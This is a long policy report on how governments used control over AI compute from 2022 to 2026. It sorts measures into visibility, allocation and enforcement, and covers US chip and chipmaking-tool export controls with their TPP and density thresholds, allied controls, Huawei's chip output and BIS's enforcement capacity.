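# Visibility, Allocation and Enforcement in Government Compute Policy, 2022 to 2025

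## Three uses of control over computing power, and how to sort a policy by them

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the chips that supply it. It is one of the three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and between 2022 and 2025 several governments began to use it to govern AI. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022, and in 2023 President Biden ordered AI companies to report their largest training runs. Other governments bought supercomputers for their researchers or wrote specific amounts of compute into their AI laws. These measures all involve hardware but otherwise have little in common. A reporting duty gives a government information, a public supercomputer gives university researchers computing power, and an export ban keeps chips out of another country.

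### Why governments took an interest in compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave two reasons for governing AI through its hardware. First, developers kept finding that more compute made better models, so the amount used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Second, compute is practical to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a concentrated supply chain produces it. Data, algorithms and skilled people do not combine these properties.

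Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip that analysts often use as a unit of comparison, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The research institute Epoch AI finds such sites with satellite images and public permits. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, thirteen large US data centers account for about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. The institute was still updating its database in late November 2026, and its *AI data centers* lists a report from that month on a Huawei site in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as an independent check on permits and company publications, which are not enough by themselves. However,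 more than four fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's count are outside those thirteen sites, and a government needs the operator to tell it whose work runs inside a building, because a photograph does not show that.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if only by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms cannot be controlled this way, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Quantifiability means that officials can measure computing power, which they cannot do with talent. They can count chips, and manufacturers publish each chip's speed, memory and bandwidth, so a legislator can write a number into a rule and an engineer can tell whether a given machine meets it.

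Concentration strengthens the other properties, because a government can reach a handful of firms more easily than thousands. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract-manufacturing market for chips of the 10-nanometer generation and below. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on to print the finest chip patterns. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors. These shares can shift, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI through chips, predicts that export controls will lose leverage if they do. Sastry and colleagues added that control over compute is also limited because better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous specialized models need little of it to begin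 with.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The same paper named three capacities that control over compute can give a government. Visibility is the ability to understand how people develop and use AI, and which developers and users matter most. Similarly, a US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must file a form with the Internal Revenue Service, which gives the agency a record of the sale without stopping it. For compute, Sastry and colleagues discussed reporting duties for cloud companies and AI developers, and a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to owner.

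Allocation means changing how AI capabilities are spread among countries, companies and projects, which a government can do by changing who gets compute. The US government does something similar with oil through the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, buying oil and later releasing it to change how much is on the market without dictating how anyone uses it. Sastry and colleagues sketched a compute reserve that would buy leading chips at market price and then resell or lease them at a pace the government chose. They also saw a weakness in the idea, since stored chips lose value as newer ones appear. Subsidized computing time for universities is a much more modest form of allocation that already exists.

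Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of rules on AI. Authorities can shut down the servers that host an online drug market even when its operators are anonymous. Similarly, they could cut off a harmful AI system's compute if someone can trace the system to the data center that runs it. Sastry and colleagues wanted this capacity in addition to allocation, which they considered blunt because it requires a government to know in advance which users will do harm, and most users do a mixture of things.

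These categories were developed by trial and error, and they overlap. A government that withholds chips from a company as a penalty is both allocating and enforcing. One workable answer is to sort each policy by its main function, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) does with customer checks. Banks must verify who their clients are, and US authorities fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures to do so. Although the penalty is severe, the checks exist to show who has access, so the paper groups the equivalent duty on compute providers with measures for tracing compute. By the same reasoning, a reporting rule belongs under visibility even when breaking it carries a heavy fine.

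### What "enforcement" can mean

The TD Bank fine illustrates a problem with the word "enforcement", which writers on compute use for three quite different activities. All three appear in Sastry and colleagues' paper.

The most ambitious use is enforcement, which means using control over compute to make AI developers obey rules about AI. The paper describes chips that communicate at full speed only with a pre-authorized set of other chips, so that nobody can assemble them into a giant cluster. In another design, each chip carries a digital license that a regulator must periodically renew, and the chip slows down or stops if the license lapses. A training run might also need cryptographic signatures from several parties before it could start. More simply, a cloud company could refuse large amounts of compute to a developer that had not submitted an audit of its model. The paper calls the hardware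 versions "highly speculative" and warns that an attacker might seize a remote off-switch.

Denying compute to a rival state is different because the government is trying to prevent the rival from acquiring a capability. The buyer in Shenzhen has broken no rule on AI, and the seller is the one who must obey.

"Policing" here means the work of the inspectors, investigators and prosecutors who make any such rule effective. A country can have a sweeping ban and very little policing. Sastry and colleagues were referring to policing when they reported "serious doubts" about whether the United States was enforcing its chip controls effectively.

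Export bans are hard to place because they fit two of the functions. Sastry and colleagues discussed them mainly under allocation, as "negative redistribution", because a ban lowers one country's share of the world's compute, much as a subsidy raises another's. They acknowledged in a footnote that export controls are arguably also enforcement, at least in part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip export controls as an enforcement mechanism and describes them as the one governments have implemented most fully.

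The stated purpose of the US controls favors the second reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the chip controls as a way to prevent China from advancing its military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. An export license is BIS's permission for a particular shipment or buyer, and BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. A government that only wanted to distribute chips differently would have no particular reason to presume denial.

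Denying chips or chipmaking equipment to a rival state therefore counts here as enforcement, while setting how much compute other countries or users may have, and on what terms, counts as allocation. Under Sastry and colleagues' classification, the export bans would move to allocation. That would leave far less under enforcement, since most of the mechanisms for making AI developers obey AI rules existed only as proposals.

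### The sorting test

Each measure faces the same three questions: what it makes someone do, what the government gains, and how far it got.

The duty a policy imposes is a better guide to its use than the speech that announced it. A law that requires a cloud company to verify its customers' identities and keep the records serves visibility, because the government gains information. If another clause lets a minister order the company to cut off a named customer, that clause serves enforcement and should be sorted separately. A policy's by-products count for less in sorting it. An exporter that applies for a license has to disclose its buyer, so BIS learns something about who wants chips, but nobody would impose a license requirement with a presumption of denial to collect that information.

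How license applications are reviewed matters as much as whether a license is required. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Exporters still needed a license, but they had a better chance of getting one, and the rule shifted from denial toward bargaining over who gets what.

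Measures also differ in how far they got. A government may have announced a measure, proposed it in a published text, brought it into force, or applied it, meaning that some company filed a report, lost a sale or paid a fine. A rule can be in force for years without anyone applying it. The final distinction is whether the measure was still standing in December 2026.

American procedure makes these stages easy to confuse. A proposed rule is a draft regulation published for comment, and it binds nobody until the agency makes it final. An interim final rule takes legal effect before or while the agency takes comments. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency that wants to skip the proposal stage must ordinarily show "good cause", such as an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to, because the Export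 Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its rules from the usual notice and comment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS's October 2023 chip rule took effect on November 17, 2023, a month before the deadline for comments.

Companies objected to this process. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 controls, and another said the agency was not ready to advise the public on its own rule. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. The complaints and the answer both seem fair, and BIS did simplify the chip definition a year later. The process matters for the sorting test because an export control can become binding law in one step, while a measure that depends on an ordinary proposed rule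 can remain a draft indefinitely.

### Operations and total processing performance

Rules on compute rely on two measurements, both based on the operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. Total operations measure the size of a training run, and operations per second measure the speed of hardware. The 2023 US executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At its theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers, a single H100 chip would need about 1,600 years to perform that many, and 20,000 of them would need about 29 days. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak.

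For export controls BIS uses a measure of its own, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the 2 in the formula is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Speeds on a manufacturer's data sheet usually include the doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the multiplication evens this out. In the 2025 text a chip reaches the main control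 threshold, a TPP of 4,800, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest one counts.

Nvidia lists the standard server version of the H100, for example, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, which halves the speed to about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Halving the advertised 16-bit speed, also 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by 16 gives the same result. Using the advertised 16-bit figure without halving it would double the TPP.

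Export rules still used TPP to measure chips in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law-firm note, reports that a chip's TPP must be less than 21,000 to qualify for case-by-case review. The H100 is well below that limit. The same rule caps memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP measures only arithmetic, and a chip that calculates quickly may still spend much of its time waiting for data.

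## Export bans on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Training a large model uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the first US chip ban set thresholds for both arithmetic and communication. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on October 7, 2022. It required a license to send China any chip that both scored 4,800 or more on the scale BIS later named TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, excluding traffic to its own memory. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

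### The October 2022 thresholds and the chips that fitted under them

Nvidia already knew roughly where the October thresholds would be, because the government had told it by letter in late August that it needed a license to sell China its main AI chip, the A100, or the forthcoming H100. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have based the thresholds on it.

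The second condition allowed Nvidia to keep selling modified chips to China. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and it followed with the H800, an H100 with a similarly slowed link. Both chips kept all of the arithmetic performance that TPP measures. Engineers can partly make up for a slow link by arranging the work so that chips keep calculating while data moves between them. For about a year, the ban therefore made Chinese buyers' computing somewhat less efficient but reduced their computing power very little. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

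Two other parts of the rule did not depend on these thresholds. One required a license for a wider range of chips if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined as a system that performs at least 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> operations per second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. The other tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, BIS's register of organizations that need a license to receive US goods. The 28 included the AI company SenseTime and seven national supercomputing centers. In January 2023, BIS extended the October controls to Macau.

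### From link speed to density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips its rules did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had banned. The revised rule dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review noted, and kept the arithmetic threshold of 4,800, which extended the ban to the A800 and the H800.

Dropping the link test would still have left a workaround. A buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips, each below the threshold, and combine them. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 do as much arithmetic as one chip at 4,800, and under the 2022 rule none of the three needed a license. BIS therefore added a second measure:

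performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters,

where the die area is, roughly, the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon.

The stricter of two tiers covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 meets the density threshold if its silicon area is about 270 square millimeters or less. A designer can stay below the density threshold by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but chip factories charge by the wafer, so the larger chip costs more for the same performance.

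The lower tier covered data-center chips that BIS thought a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. These were chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could send them to China without a license if they notified BIS beforehand and the government did not object within 25 days. The same rule applied to chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, if their TPP was 4,800 or more. BIS did not restrict such chips with a lower TPP.

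Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The table shows how both rules apply to five Nvidia chips, using the speeds and die sizes Nvidia publishes.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
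| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 falls just outside the lower tier because its TPP is 32 points too low for one condition and its density is 0.3 too low for the other. It has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput, so the second rule, unlike the first, reduced the training power available to Chinese buyers.

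### Countries and owners

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS cited credible press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. The extension covered countries in BIS's groups for national security concerns, missile technology and US arms embargoes, except for close allies in those groups. BIS would generally presume approval for countries outside the arms-embargo group, but it kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the embargoed group, which includes China.

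Under a separate clause, anyone who knew that a controlled chip was going to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to a subsidiary of such a company, now needed a license wherever the buyer was located. A Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the license requirement by taking delivery of H100s at a data center in Singapore or Frankfurt. It could still rent time on chips that someone else owned, which BIS left unrestricted while it asked cloud companies for comments.

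In January 2025 BIS published the diffusion framework, a worldwide licensing scheme that moved the ownership clause's duty for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and for a year exporters could not tell whether the older duty, one of the main safeguards against evasion, was still in force. BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, in guidance that the law firm Crowell & Moring summarized. The duty still applied to subsidiaries anywhere in the world because it had existed since November 2023, before the framework. Legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, at least until further notice.

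### Memory, foundries and the H20

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers could get only from abroad. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) placed this memory under export controls in December 2024. The controls apply to stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every type then in production. They targeted companies such as Huawei, which could have processors manufactured in China but depended on Korean memory. They did not cover memory already mounted in a finished processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

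Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs and may not know what the finished product can do. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any design that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS said this warning had several weaknesses. A chip with fewer transistors could still meet the threshold for export controls. A customer could order chips with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package them into something more powerful. Contracts could bar a foundry from examining the design files, and some customers were intermediaries or shell companies.

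The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips must presume that an advanced logic chip (roughly the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer) is a controlled data-center chip that needs a license to go anywhere in the world. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the chip's designer. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. The presumption also does not apply if the chip is confirmed to have fewer than 30 billion transistors, either by a foundry that packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries or by one of 24 approved packaging companies. BIS chose the manufacturing generation and the transistor count because the foundry and the packager can check them without relying on the customer's word.

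A smaller designer in Taiwan or an allied country could qualify as "authorized" without prior approval if it gave the foundry information about itself to pass on to BIS. From April 13, 2026, it also had to apply for full approval, and its interim status expired 180 days after it applied. The foundry rule outlasted the diffusion framework, which BIS had published a day before the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists the rule as still in effect in mid-2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption in November 2026.

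In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government did not need to publish a new rule, because the October 2022 rule allows BIS to impose a license requirement on a single company by individual notice. The notice also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The H20 was strong in both, and could read from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could not use, and the administration later let sales resume on negotiated terms.

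Individual notices are fast, and they spare BIS from rewriting a formula each time Nvidia designs a new chip. But they also leave other companies unsure which chips will need a license. In early 2025, for example, a company could not have learned from the 2023 thresholds that the H20 would soon need one.

### Tools and the people who service them

A ban on AI chips immediately reduces the computing power developers can buy. A ban on chipmaking equipment works more slowly, because a factory can keep running the machines it already owns and is constrained when it tries to expand or move to a finer process. Advanced factories take years to build and equip, so a tool that China cannot buy in 2023 may mean fewer chips in 2026. The effect of an equipment ban can also last longer, because lithography machines are harder to smuggle than chips. They weigh many tons and need the manufacturer's engineers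 to install them.

BIS imposed both bans in October 2022. The controls on listed chipmaking tools took effect immediately, two weeks before those on chips. The rule also required a license for any other item under US export jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knew it would help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips of the 16/14-nanometer generation or finer, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometers or less, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. BIS also controlled parts and equipment for Chinese toolmakers, which might otherwise have built replacements for the restricted machines. A second rule in October 2023 added more types of equipment and extended the controls to more countries.

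Controls on chipmaking tools work slowly, except for the rule on "US persons". Since October 12, 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, even if no American product is involved. Support includes shipping equipment, arranging its shipment and servicing it. BIS reasoned that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it too hard for an engineer to know which chips would end up in weapons. Chip factories need constant maintenance, so the rule affected plants that were already running, and American equipment companies withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days. The wording also alarmed universities, and a year later BIS confirmed that the license requirement did not cover clerical work or published research.

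Foreign-owned factories in China initially faced looser restrictions. BIS promised case-by-case review for plants whose owners were headquartered in the United States or allied countries, and it let some receive equipment without a license for each shipment. Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS withdrew this standing permission from three of them at the end of 2025.

### Goods made outside the United States

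Many controlled chips and tools never pass through the United States, so an ordinary export ban would miss them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule subjects a foreign-made item to US licensing if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose major equipment came from such technology, and if the item is going to a destination, company or use that BIS has named. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan with American tools, so a Chinese designer that orders a controlled chip there needs US permission to receive it, even if no American company takes part in the sale. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under an older version of the rule, over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries made and Huawei or its affiliates received.

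Chipmaking tools were harder to control than chips. In 2024, BIS found that Chinese factories were still buying foreign-made machines that relied on American technology, and that December it issued two new foreign direct product rules. One applies to specified advanced tools bound for Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The other applies to a longer list of tools bound for factories that BIS marks on the Entity List. At the same time, BIS added 140 organizations to the list and marked nine of them and seven already listed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

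Both rules cover a machine that merely contains a chip made with American equipment. In its guidance on the Entity List rule, BIS told exporters to treat any chip inside a tool as a sign that the tool is covered, since chip factories nearly everywhere use American machines. Modern chipmaking tools presumably all contain chips, so on paper the United States claimed authority over almost every such tool in the world headed for the factories the rules target.

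BIS then gave up much of this authority through exemptions. The new product rules largely exempt companies in countries that can control the key equipment themselves, including the Netherlands and Japan, as well as exports from some other countries with equivalent controls. These exemptions give governments a reason to write their own rules, because their companies then avoid American licensing requirements.

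### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The American ban on chipmaking equipment depended on the Netherlands and Japan from the start. ASML is Dutch, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete with American ones in several other kinds of equipment. If only American companies had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought some of the same equipment from Dutch or Japanese ones.

The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. In June 2023 it published a license requirement for the company's more advanced immersion machines, effective September 1. Immersion machines, an older technology, print with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. They cannot draw the finest patterns in one exposure, but a factory can use them to make 7-nanometer chips by exposing the same layer several times. The Dutch rule covered the NXT:2000i and newer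 models. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two older models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing of those two models in September 2024, and in April 2025 it extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment.

On July 23, 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection. Like the Dutch rule, the Japanese rule does not name China. It requires individual licenses for most destinations but simplifies the procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions. In April 2024, Japan announced further controls, including one on electron microscopes used to examine chips.

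The Japanese and Dutch controls closed much of the gap between American and allied sales, but they came late. Japan's took effect nine months after the US tool controls, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after. Both governments also announced their measures months in advance, which gave Chinese buyers time to order.

### What China bought and what it could make

Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. Some of this was stockpiling ahead of tighter rules. Much of the rest went to factories for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly do not cover. The SEMI totals also include foreign-owned plants in China. The controls therefore did not stop China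 from buying equipment in bulk, but these figures are weak evidence about its access to the most advanced equipment, the only kind the controls were meant to block.

China's domestic chip production is better evidence of how well the equipment controls worked. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. Making one good chip is much easier than making millions cheaply, so the phone did not prove that the controls had failed, as many people thought. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the usable share of Huawei's newest AI chips had doubled in a year, from 20 percent to about 40 percent, which still left more than half the output unusable.

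Estimates of how many advanced AI chips Huawei can make vary. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Both figures are small compared with the millions of processors Nvidia sells each year, and each Huawei chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best.

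Huawei's sales also overstate what Chinese factories can do. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of processor silicon that ended up with Huawei through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so the stock would be enough for up to a million chips. The foundry rule came too late to prevent this. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 control. The growth in Huawei's chip numbers in 2025 therefore came partly from earlier leaks and is weak evidence of how fast SMIC was improving. Huawei's output as the stocks run out would be better evidence.

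Researchers have measured the resulting gap in two ways. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners have reasons to conceal their clusters. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared new production instead. He estimated that the AI chips Huawei made that year had about 5 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia made, and he expected the share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 because Nvidia was growing faster.

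It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. American companies were spending far more on data centers anyway and would probably have led without a ban. BIS stated in January 2025 that its rules had significantly reduced China's ability to make advanced AI chips, but it was assessing its own policy, and it conceded in the same document that the controls had not entirely prevented diversion. Statements from Chinese companies may be stronger evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

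### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics say the bans create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Soon after the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the space American companies left. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 to 50 percent. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the question, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese cloud company that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's. When the ban removed that choice, Huawei gained customers, revenue and engineers who found the faults in its software. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment benefited in the same way.

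BIS argued in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. China's policies from well before 2022 support this claim. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set targets for replacing foreign technology. On this view, selling China more chips and tools would not have persuaded its government to give up this goal, and the tools would have helped it succeed sooner.

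The bans seem to have strengthened China's existing drive for self-sufficiency. China raised a third round of its chip fund in May 2024, and at 344 billion yuan it was larger than the first two combined. BIS itself reported that China was responding to the controls by paying for research, building new facilities and funding domestic toolmakers.

How much the chip ban helps Huawei depends mostly on the controls on chipmaking tools and memory. Even with every customer in China, Huawei would sell few chips if SMIC could not make them and nobody would supply the memory. If the controls hold, Huawei's captive market will be worth little for some years. If Chinese factories find substitutes quickly, the chip ban will have helped to pay for them. The evidence up to 2025 favors the first outcome for AI chips, although improving yields show that this could change.

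China retaliated against the December 2024 package by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite exports (Holland & Knight, 2024). Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use these materials, and China dominates the supply of several of them.

### A denial policy that also collects information

The package counts as enforcement under the sorting test, in the sense that it denies compute to a rival state. Sellers may not ship chips, memory, tools or services without a license, which BIS mostly presumes it will refuse. Companies lost sales and withdrew staff as a result. Until 2025, the license requirement for countries such as Saudi Arabia mainly supported this denial, since BIS justified it by the risk that the chips would be sent on to China, though it looks more like allocation in that BIS generally expected to approve the exports.

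The controls also give officials a good deal of information about exports. BIS expected the October 2022 rule to bring in 1,700 additional license applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and related computers. Since 2023, exporters have had to use their electronic shipment filings to mark certain computing products that meet the chip thresholds. The advance notices for lower-tier chips give officials 25 days to look into a Chinese buyer before the chips ship.

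The foundry rule has the most extensive reporting requirements. Every quarter, beginning with a report due on May 31, 2025, foundries must tell BIS which authorized designers ordered controlled chips, what the products were and how many they sold. They also complete a vetting form on each designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether someone is paying a suspiciously high price. Foundries file the reports in return for an exemption from the ban, and BIS wanted the information mainly to catch diversion. The reporting would otherwise count as a visibility measure.

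The government learns from all of this who buys and designs chips, but almost nothing about the models that developers train on them. Outsiders learn even less, because the law generally requires BIS to keep license information confidential unless it finds that release is in the national interest. Researchers trying to assess the bans therefore cannot see most of the license applications that would best show how the bans work in practice.

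## How the chip bans were policed

A license requirement stops only sellers who mean to obey it. Stopping the others takes inspectors, investigators and prosecutors, and BIS had few of them when the chip bans began. It also had to police the much broader controls on trade with Russia. Congress raised BIS's budget in 2023 but then held it level until 2026. By then, hundreds of thousands of banned chips had probably reached China.

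### Budget, staff and inspections

Congress gave BIS about $141 million for fiscal year 2022 and $191 million for 2023, then kept the budget at that level through 2025. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that BIS used its recent increases mainly for the Russia controls and for a new office that protects communications supply chains. Funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

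Under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought $239 million for national security work alone, about twice the 2024 amount, in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress provided $235 million for the whole agency, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and BIS has requested $450 million for 2027. Its enforcement unit had $87 million in 2025, according to testimony covered in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026), and received $122 million in 2026.

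Officers abroad matter especially for chip controls, because only someone on site can see whether a buyer still has the chips. BIS had about a dozen export control officers overseas in 2024. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the enforcement unit had 25 officials stationed abroad and 299 positions in all. The 2027 request would raise these numbers to 65 and 669, and the unit's budget to $301 million. Kessler called the unit's resources "spread too thin" and said it should be "orders of magnitude larger". An agency head asking for money has a reason to say this, but government auditors also found serious problems.

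The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects foreign buyers mainly through end-use checks, which are visits made either before it approves a license or after the goods arrive. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, although BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025. The checks covered every kind of good that BIS controls, while Nvidia alone was selling millions of AI processors a year. The comparison is rough because one visit to a data center can cover thousands of chips, but BIS clearly could not visit most buyers.

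BIS conducted or ordered 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compared these numbers with total exports of about two million items a year. Even in 2023, BIS selected about one export in 8,000. Most US exports to China are ordinary goods that need no license, so this ratio makes the coverage look worse than it was. Checks in China are also a poor way to find banned chips, since they start from recorded shipments to known buyers.

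The auditors' findings on follow-up are more damaging. Of the 642 checks BIS selected in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and about half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to put a buyer with an unsatisfactory result on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit, because their software could not alert them to overdue checks. A month earlier the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had found similar failures in BIS's work on Russia and Belarus, including a lack of detailed procedures for the checks, and more money would not have fixed all of these problems.

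An August 2025 law requires BIS to report annually to congressional committees on end-use checks and on certain license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

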